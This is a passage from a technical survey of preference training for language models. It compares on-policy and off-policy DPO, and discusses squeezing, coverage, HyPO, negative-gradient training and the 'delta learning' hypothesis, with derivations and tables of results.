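On-policy preference training usually produces a better model than off-policy training, even with the same loss. Guo and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 with online AI feedback. In their method, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the model in training writes two responses to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and DPO trains on that pair. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and negative gradients both help. They classify both as mode-seeking, which means that both let a model settle on some good responses instead of covering every response in the data.

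In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang and colleagues tested several explanations and concluded that sampling from the model is essential. Their offline models were better than their online models at telling chosen responses from rejected ones but wrote worse responses.

### A comparison with the same loss

Many earlier comparisons of online and offline training set PPO against DPO, which changes the algorithm as well as the data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO for both, training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline run used human preference pairs directly. For the online run, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the SFT model, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. Both runs started from the same SFT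 model and took the same number of steps with the same settings.

The online run won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less preference data. A further round of sampling and training, without any new human labels, also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

It is puzzling that training on the model's own responses helps, because the reward model that scores them was trained only on the same preference pairs, and sampling adds no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that training directly on the pairs and training online with a reward model produce the same language model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions and training reaches the exact optimum. Since online training helps in practice, real training must depart from these assumptions in a way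 that favours it.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. The best of 25 samples may be better than a typical chosen response in the human data, and it probably differs more from the rejected response it is paired with. These differences in quality may explain some of the gap.

### Sampled responses are safer to push down

Ren and Sutherland use the squeezing effect to explain the advantage of training on the model's own responses. The model being trained often gives a low probability to responses written by people or other models, and its own samples tend to be more likely. In the four-token example, lowering the probability of an unlikely token raised the probability of the most likely token, whereas lowering the probability of the most likely token raised the probabilities of all the others.

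The difference is easiest to see on average. Suppose that training samples a token from the model and pushes it down, whichever token it is. Token $y$ comes up with probability $\pi_y$, so the average change in the logit of token $i$ is

$$\sum_y \pi_y\, s\,\big(\pi_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\big) = s\,\pi_i - s\,\pi_i = 0.$$

Unlikely tokens still cause squeezing when the model samples them, but this happens rarely, and the frequent updates that lower the probability of likely tokens cancel the effect. Off-policy rejected responses don't have this balance. If they consist mostly of unlikely tokens, each update that lowers their probability widens the gap between the most likely token and the others.

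On this account, the probability of a rejected response matters more than its source. Raising the probability of off-policy rejected responses before DPO should therefore bring some of the same benefit. Ren and Sutherland did this with extra SFT on the rejected responses, and the final model improved, though reduced squeezing may not be the reason.

### Offline pairs leave gaps

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *The Importance of Online Data*. The KL penalty in RLHF grows when the model starts to write strange text, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the responses in its pairs.

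Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of about 50% each and a third, gibberish response a probability of one in a million. The pairs compare only the first two, whose rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 1$. The best model gives these two 73% and 27%. A model that gives them 66% and 24%, and the gibberish 10%, has almost the same margin and therefore almost the same DPO loss. If this model sampled its own responses, the gibberish would appear in about one in ten samples and add about 1.1 to the KL divergence.

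Song and colleagues turn this into a condition on the data. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model, which covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt and response.}$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Both DPO and RLHF then fall short of the best achievable objective by at most an amount of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is a coverage constant defined differently for each method. DPO has no guarantee unless the coverage condition holds for every possible policy, whereas RLHF needs it to hold only for policies near the reference model.

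RLHF gets the weaker condition because its penalty keeps the trained model nearby. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, training can raise the average reward by at most $2R$. The optimal model has to do at least as well on the full objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

The theorem shows which method needs better coverage, but not how much the two methods will differ in performance. A softmax never gives a response zero probability, so $C$ is always finite, but it can be extremely large for long responses. Song and colleagues note that even the constant for nearby policies can grow exponentially with the allowed KL divergence.

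Pairs sampled from the starting model can also become less like the model's own responses as training changes the model. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend several rounds of DPO, with new pairs and a new reference model in each round.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model:

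$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Nobody labels the fresh samples as good or bad, so any benefit must come from keeping the model close to the reference model on the responses it generates.

| Model and test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, summaries, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, KL divergence from the reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
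| Pythia-2.8B, summaries, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, KL divergence from the reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

Before preference training, Llama scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.10 on MT-Bench, so HyPO avoided almost all of the drop in MT-Bench score that DPO caused. These results support the coverage account, although a larger $\beta$ or less training might also have kept plain DPO closer to the reference model. HyPO's win rate on summaries was still lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar set-up, so limiting drift probably doesn't account for all of the benefit of online training.

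Swamy and colleagues also doubt that coverage explains the whole gap, because their online and offline runs used the same regularisation and SimPO does well with no reference model. Neither point is decisive. DPO's regularisation acts only on the responses in its pairs, so replacing the pairs with fresh samples also changes where it acts. And although SimPO does well, better coverage might still improve it.

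### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that recognising a good response is a simpler skill than producing one. In a maze, for example, checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction.

A language model faces the walker's problem at every token. Leave out the reference model and set $\beta = 1$. For the best model, the logit of the next token $a$ after a partial response $s$ is then, up to a constant,

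$$Q^*(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \,\text{starting with}\, s,a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The reward model has to learn $r$ only for finished responses, whereas the language model's logits have to summarise the rewards of every possible way to continue a partial response. On this account, reward-model training first finds a fairly simple rule that fits the preferences. Online training then searches only among models that are optimal for simple rules, while offline DPO has to search among all models that fit the preference pairs.

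Several of their experiments support this. Reward models that score whole responses predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards did, and were also better at picking the best of many sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as one that matched the language model's size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity.

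The account also predicts that online training stops helping when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways, each time adding a round of online DPO to a model trained with offline DPO. With summaries of only two words, online training added at most about 1 percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this test, although another epoch of offline training still raised the score slightly.

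Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so offline pairs cover them better, and a two-word rejected response has fewer positions where squeezing can occur. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model labelled samples for new posts without access to the human summaries. It may have labelled them badly, and bad labels would remove the benefit whichever explanation of that benefit is correct.

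Another of their experiments fits this account less well. When the researchers replaced the human data with pairs sampled from the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO. The offline pairs were already on-policy, and adding a separate judge brought no clear advantage. A further round with samples from the DPO-trained model did help. The squeezing and coverage accounts would predict this, because the model had moved away from the original pairs.

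In Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, the model learned to recognise valid routes but never wrote one. This is also evidence against the idea that a language model has to learn to write good responses before it can judge them. Explicit reward models may generalise better on chat for another reason, such as depending less on exact wording.

### A small share of on-policy data

Training may need only a few of the model's own responses. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback pairs and added on-policy rejected responses in different proportions. They did this first with chosen responses that a reward model rated as good, then with ones it rated as poor.

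| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Using 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good, but by only 1.9 points when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case, and truthfulness fell slightly with the good responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. The two datasets probably also differed in their rejected responses, since their scores without on-policy data match those of runs that used different tiers of rejected response.

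Squeezing alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. With 10% on-policy data, most of the rejected responses were still off-policy, so most of the squeezing should have remained, and raising the share to 20% should have reduced it further. A coverage effect could level off early if a few samples are enough to correct the model's most common faults.

The importance of the chosen responses fits the cancellation described above. If lowering the probability of the model's own samples has little effect on average, the chosen responses must mostly determine what the model learns. Pan and colleagues show that one form of online DPO, with fixed chosen responses and freshly sampled rejected ones, is nearly equivalent to SFT.

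### Training only on wrong answers

If the squeezing account is right, a model should be able to learn from training that lowers the probability of its own mistakes without directly raising the probability of any response. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, sampling eight solutions per problem and checking the final answers with a program. One run only raised the probability of correct solutions, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. They compared these with PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each solution against the others sampled for the same problem.

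The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
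| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only on wrong solutions raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH almost as much as PPO did, without lowering accuracy at 256 attempts. Training only on correct solutions made the model's solutions less varied, so it solved fewer problems when given many attempts. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

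In the four-token example, suppose B, which has a probability of 20%, is correct and the others are wrong. Training samples a token and pushes it down only if it is wrong. With $s = 1$, the average change in logit is −0.14 for A, +0.16 for B, and close to zero for C and D. Applying these average changes raises B from 20% to 25% and lowers A, the most likely token, from 70% to 65%, although no step pushes B up directly.

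On average, pushing up correct samples would have exactly the same effect as pushing down wrong ones, because the total probability of correct responses and the total probability of wrong responses add up to one. The difference between Zhu and colleagues' two runs must therefore come from the limited number of samples and other details of training.

With only eight samples, reinforcing correct solutions raises the probability of those that were sampled and lowers that of all others, including correct ones that weren't sampled. The reinforced solutions are then more likely to be sampled again. Lowering the probability of a wrong solution instead spreads that probability among all the alternatives, according to how likely they already are. Consistent with this, entropy on the test problems fell quickly in the run on correct solutions but stayed close to its original level in the run on wrong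 ones.

This is good evidence that negative gradients on a model's own mistakes needn't cause harmful squeezing. The study didn't include a run trained on another model's mistakes, so it doesn't show that those would have done worse. The method also relied on a capable starting model, which could already solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 attempts.

### When correct and wrong responses are alike

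On-policy sampling does less to prevent gradient entanglement, because one model's samples often resemble each other. Deng, Ren and colleagues studied this in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). When answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO contrasts the correct responses with the wrong ones, much as DPO contrasts a chosen response with a rejected one.

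For each problem, the researchers sampled eight responses, applied a single GRPO update to the original model, and measured how much the probability of the correct responses changed. Many gained very little, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share lost probability. Most of these responses gained much more when the researchers removed the negative gradients.

The smallest gains occurred when the wrong responses were nearly right. One problem asked for the number of odd primes below 30. A wrong response followed the correct method but left 29 off its list of odd numbers and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token in it, including the correct steps. A version of the CHES score for groups of responses helped identify problems with small gains. For the DeepSeek model, the ten highest-scoring problems out of 57 included five of the ten with the smallest gains,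 whereas ten chosen at random would include about two.

Removing all negative gradients lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8, although a single problem on one small test accounts for half of that drop. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the negative gradients on the tokens that most reduced the probability of correct responses. This raised the average by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons, though small tests also contributed much of that gain.

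Squeezing can also persist in on-policy training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies two conditions under which correct responses gain little probability or lose it in GRPO: the model assigns low probability to the wrong responses, or their embeddings resemble those of the correct ones. A long sampled response can easily contain some unlikely tokens, and the cancellation holds only on average over many samples.

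The refusal experiment is the clearest evidence that on-policy pairs are not always better. Training on its on-policy pairs, many of which contained two similar refusals, made the models refuse less often, while training on off-policy pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer did not. Sampling from the model provides rejected responses that it is more likely to produce, but someone still has to select pairs whose responses differ in the way the training is meant to teach.

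## Does the gain come from good chosen responses or from the contrast?

Chosen responses matter most when they are better than what the model already writes. When they aren't, the model can still improve by learning from the difference between a mediocre response and a worse one. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, partly because improving the chosen response usually also widens the gap between it and the rejected one.

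### What the optimum depends on

Let $p_c(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $p_r(y \mid x)$ the distribution of rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that if each pair combines independent draws from these two distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

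Counting pairs shows why. Take two responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur in proportion to $p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ in proportion to $p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. The share of these pairs in which $a$ wins is therefore

$$\frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(a)\,p_r(b) + p_c(b)\,p_r(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}\right).$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward of a response is $\log(p_c/p_r)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the margins reproduce these shares, so the implicit reward must equal $\log(p_c/p_r)$ plus a constant. Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula. The result doesn't require human preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

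Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a trait, such as including a worked example, appears in 30% of chosen responses, 10% of rejected ones and 20% of the reference model's. Responses with the trait get a weight of $0.20 \times 0.30/0.10 = 0.60$, and those without it get $0.80 \times 0.70/0.90 = 0.62$. After training, the trait appears in $0.60/1.22$, or 49%, of the model's responses, compared with 30% of the chosen ones.

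At $\beta = 1$, the trained model would match the chosen rate of 30% only if the reference model started at the rejected rate of 10%. More generally, when the rejected responses come from the reference model, $p_r$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the optimum is exactly $p_c$. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. But the limit disappears at the usual values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the trait would appear in more than 99.99% of responses at the optimum even if the reference model started at 10%, though real training stops long before reaching that point.

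The formula also gives no special role to the chosen responses. Doubling a trait's frequency among them changes its ratio as much as halving its frequency among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues give a separate reason why the rejected responses may matter less. Suppose two sets of rejected responses differ only in the kinds of bad answer they contain, and those kinds are rare among the chosen responses. With either set, the ratio is the same for good answers and low for bad ones, so the optimum hardly changes.

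Both arguments have limits. In ordinary datasets, a judge compares the two responses to decide which is chosen, so the chosen and rejected responses aren't independent draws. The ratio is also undefined for responses that appear in neither distribution, including almost everything the model will later write.

### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues tested the roles of the chosen and rejected responses on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed SFT but not preference training. They gathered five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for different pairings, averaged over three runs. The gap is the difference between the average reward-model scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

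| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.7 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |

When the best response was always chosen, varying the rejected response changed the win rate by at most 2.9 points. When the worst response was always rejected, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points. But they also widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses from 3.6 to 7.6, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of chosen quality. Comparing best-over-low pairs with low-over-worst pairs is fairer because their gaps are similar, and the best-over-low pairs still led by 8.7 points.

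The researchers then built datasets that controlled the gap and the chosen quality separately:

| Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the gap in reward-model score between chosen and rejected responses was nearly equal, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 percentage points if the gap was large and 7.1 if it was small. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap raised it by only 1.4 or 0.8 points. Each extra point of reward-model score in the chosen responses raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each extra point in the gap. Even training on the weakest dataset raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%.

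A comparison with SFT further supports the view that the gain comes from imitating good chosen responses. Online DPO with fixed chosen responses and freshly sampled rejected ones should be nearly equivalent to SFT. With the best UltraFeedback responses as the chosen ones, it reached 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same responses reached 35.8. The two methods were within a point on four other benchmarks.

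Contrast with bad responses did help on tests other than AlpacaEval, however. Ordinary DPO on best-over-worst pairs scored 77.4 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, against 74.1 for SFT on the best responses. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, DPO scored 64.8 and SFT scored 61.6. DPO raised the model's starting score on both tests, while SFT lowered it slightly.

### Learning from two weak responses

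Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from a pair of chosen and rejected responses even if it already writes better responses than both. Imitating the chosen response would then do nothing or cause harm, so any improvement would have to come from the difference between the two responses.

Their simplest experiment defines quality as the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 such sections per answer, more than any response in the runs below.

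| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

After training on pairs in which the chosen response had three sections and the rejected one had two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The density ratio can't predict this because neither the chosen nor the rejected responses include answers with 81 sections. The model learned to prefer more sections and kept adding them far beyond the range of the data. The experiment also shows the danger of learning from contrast alone, since the pairs don't indicate how many sections are enough.

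The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The chosen answers were no better than the model's usual output, so imitation can't easily explain the gain.

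The largest experiment by Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. The official Tülu 3 recipe generates responses with several strong models and uses GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the recipe's prompts but always used a small Qwen 2.5 model's response as the chosen one and the next smaller model's response as the rejected one, without judging individual responses.

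| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model | 12.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, without further training | 7.2 | 44.2 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 3B, without further training | 17.8 | 64.0 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| Tülu after DPO, 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Tülu after DPO, 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
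| Tülu after DPO on the official pairs | 32.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs worked about as well as training on the official data (63.4 against 63.0), although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The Qwen models were weaker on average, but both were better than the Tülu model at MATH, so some of the improvement there could be imitation. The 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs give cleaner evidence, because the 1.5B model was far worse than Tülu at AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and GSM8K, and Tülu still improved on all three.

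### How large does the delta need to be?

Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. They measured the delta as the difference between the two models' average ratings from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the delta until the delta reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model gave worse results than expected from the delta, probably because those responses were so much weaker than the starting model's.

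The researchers compared chosen models using the pairing that worked best for each. Making the chosen model stronger also brought little further improvement once it was about as strong as the Tülu model. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it kept improving as that model got stronger. Still, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. The comparison may understate what SFT can do, since the Tülu model had already been trained on human-written and GPT-4o responses.

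Training on two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. Their chosen responses were the best available, so good chosen responses are not enough for DPO to help. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because it makes good behaviour less likely. The density ratio does not explain the damage. If the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly the same, the ratio is close to 1 and the optimum is close to the reference model. The damage must therefore come from how training moves probability, perhaps through overlapping gradients.

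### Why two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The input is a vector $x$ of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane $x$ lies on. A unit vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane defines the correct classifier. The student $\theta_0$ and the two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, are also vectors, and each one's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$.

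Training pushes the student towards the label of the better teacher, $\theta_c$, and away from that of the worse one, $\theta_r$. When the teachers agree, the pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor the two teachers are. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors, and it matters only if it reinforces the student's own. The student starts to improve if

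$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\, v_\perp \rangle,$$

where $e_0$ and $v_\perp$ are the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

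The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along $v$ and its accuracy falls to 57%, lower than either teacher's. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the margin grows. The much larger gains in the Tülu experiment must depend on something else, such as abilities the model already had but rarely used.

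### What does the delta contain?

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, distinguish two kinds of delta. One is the difference in ability between the models that write the responses. The other is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems and also tested it on science and code.

Weak pairs worked here as well. When a 7B model's solutions were always chosen over a 3B model's, DPO improved Nemotron at mathematics about as much as it did with verified solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron worse.

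Lee and colleagues next kept the 3B model as the source of rejected responses and used progressively stronger models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, while those in science and code rose. The researchers attribute this to the growing delta, but the chosen responses were improving at the same time. The fixed-worst experiment of Pan and colleagues has the same ambiguity, but they attribute their result to the better chosen responses.

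To test whether the difference between chosen and rejected responses matters mainly because of correct answers, Lee and colleagues had one 4B model write all the responses and paired them in every combination of correct and incorrect. Across these pairings, the trained model averaged between 71.9% and 73.0% in mathematics, up from about 71.1% before training. Choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

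This interpretation doesn't explain why training helped in both directions. For small steps, swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the update. If the contrast between correct and incorrect solutions improves the model in one direction, it should harm the model in the other, whichever aspect of quality is responsible. Some of the gain therefore probably came from an effect of DPO that doesn't depend on which response is better, or from noise in the evaluation. In the experiment with Llama's own answers, however, reversing the pairs did make the model worse.

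Lee and colleagues also asked a judge model to rate each solution on five aspects of its reasoning, and selected the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on 5,000 selected pairs did about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was step coherence, or how logically each step follows from the one before. Selecting for a large difference probably also favours pairs whose chosen response is better, so this result is stronger evidence that careful selection helps than that contrast matters more than quality.

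### Which model should write the rejected responses?

The most direct way to test the effect of the rejected response is to vary it and keep everything else fixed. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first trained each model by SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then by DPO on 24,248 new problems. For each new problem, the chosen response was always the same verified GPT-4o solution, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test.

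The table gives accuracy on 5,000 unseen problems, averaged over four sampled attempts. The range in the fourth column covers all the smaller Qwen models that supplied rejected responses.

| Student | Before DPO | More SFT, on the chosen responses | DPO, rejected from smaller models | DPO, rejected from the original student | DPO, rejected from the student after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
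| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

DPO always beat SFT trained on the same chosen responses when the rejected responses came from a smaller model. When the rejected responses were the student's own mistakes, DPO did worse than SFT for every student except the largest. Changing only the source of the rejected responses changed the 7B student's accuracy by up to 5.8 points. The pattern in mathematics was similar but weaker.

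One likely reason is that a student's own mistakes are often nearly right. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. A near miss might compute the maximum correctly but never return a negative number. Lowering the probability of that program penalises the correct step along with the mistake. A program that returns the smallest number contrasts more clearly with the correct one. GRPO has the same difficulty when correct and wrong samples resemble each other.

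Only part of DPO's gain over SFT depends on the rejected program being a failed attempt at the same problem. For the 14B student, SFT on the chosen responses scored 60.9%, and DPO scored the same when the rejected responses were gibberish of matching length. DPO scored 61.7% with shuffled code from failed programs, 62.0% with intact failed programs for other problems, and 62.6% with failed programs for the same problem. Failed programs for other problems therefore produced more than half of the gain over SFT. DPO may have taught the student to avoid general features of weak models' code.

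Cai and colleagues also propose that rejected responses work better when the reference model assigns them low probability. They generated eight candidates per problem from each source and used either the unlikely or the likely ones as rejected responses. Unlikely candidates gave better results for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. But this can't be the main reason smaller models are better sources. Likely candidates from the 7B model had a much higher average log-probability per token under the reference model than unlikely candidates from the 14B student (−0.18 against −0.36), yet they produced the better result (61.5% against 59.9%).

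These findings may show that some squeezing is useful, though they seem to conflict with the squeezing account, in which pushing down unlikely responses is harmful. When the 7B student trained on its own mistakes after SFT, it solved 58.6% of problems by always taking the most likely token, but only 52.7% when it sampled. With rejected responses from the 0.5B model, the figures were 60.5% and 58.5%. Much of the difference between the two sources of rejected responses therefore appears only in sampled answers, as one would expect if pushing down unlikely programs concentrates probability on the student's best guess, while pushing down its own likely programs spreads probability out.

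Keeping the probability of the chosen responses high didn't explain the results either. The log-probability that the 14B student gave the chosen solutions fell by 10.2 when the rejected responses came from the 3B model, and by 6.8 when they were the student's own mistakes after SFT. Yet training with the 3B model's responses produced the better model. Adding reward calibration to that run reduced the fall to 5.9, but accuracy when always picking the most likely token stayed at 64.3%.

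### Contrast in full training pipelines

Developers have since used delta learning in complete training pipelines. For its Olmo 3 family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI used reasoning by Qwen3-32B as the chosen responses and reasoning by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. It reported in December 2025 that SFT on the chosen responses hurt the model, while DPO on the pairs helped and was also useful preparation for reinforcement learning.

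In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) evaluated the 7B Olmo model on 12 benchmarks. Its average was 69.3 after SFT, 69.8 after DPO and 72.0 after reinforcement learning. Some individual scores changed more than the average did after DPO. Nine rose, but IFEval fell from 81.9 to 77.3.

Liu and colleagues used the same pairs to train Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Plain DPO made it less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe didn't cause this problem in an ordinary model, and the researchers traced it to the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens with that mechanism on, compared with 5% with it off. With it off, DPO also raised the average from 71.6 to 72.7. The initial failure is therefore weak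 evidence against learning from contrast, though this technical fault could have been mistaken for a problem with the data.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

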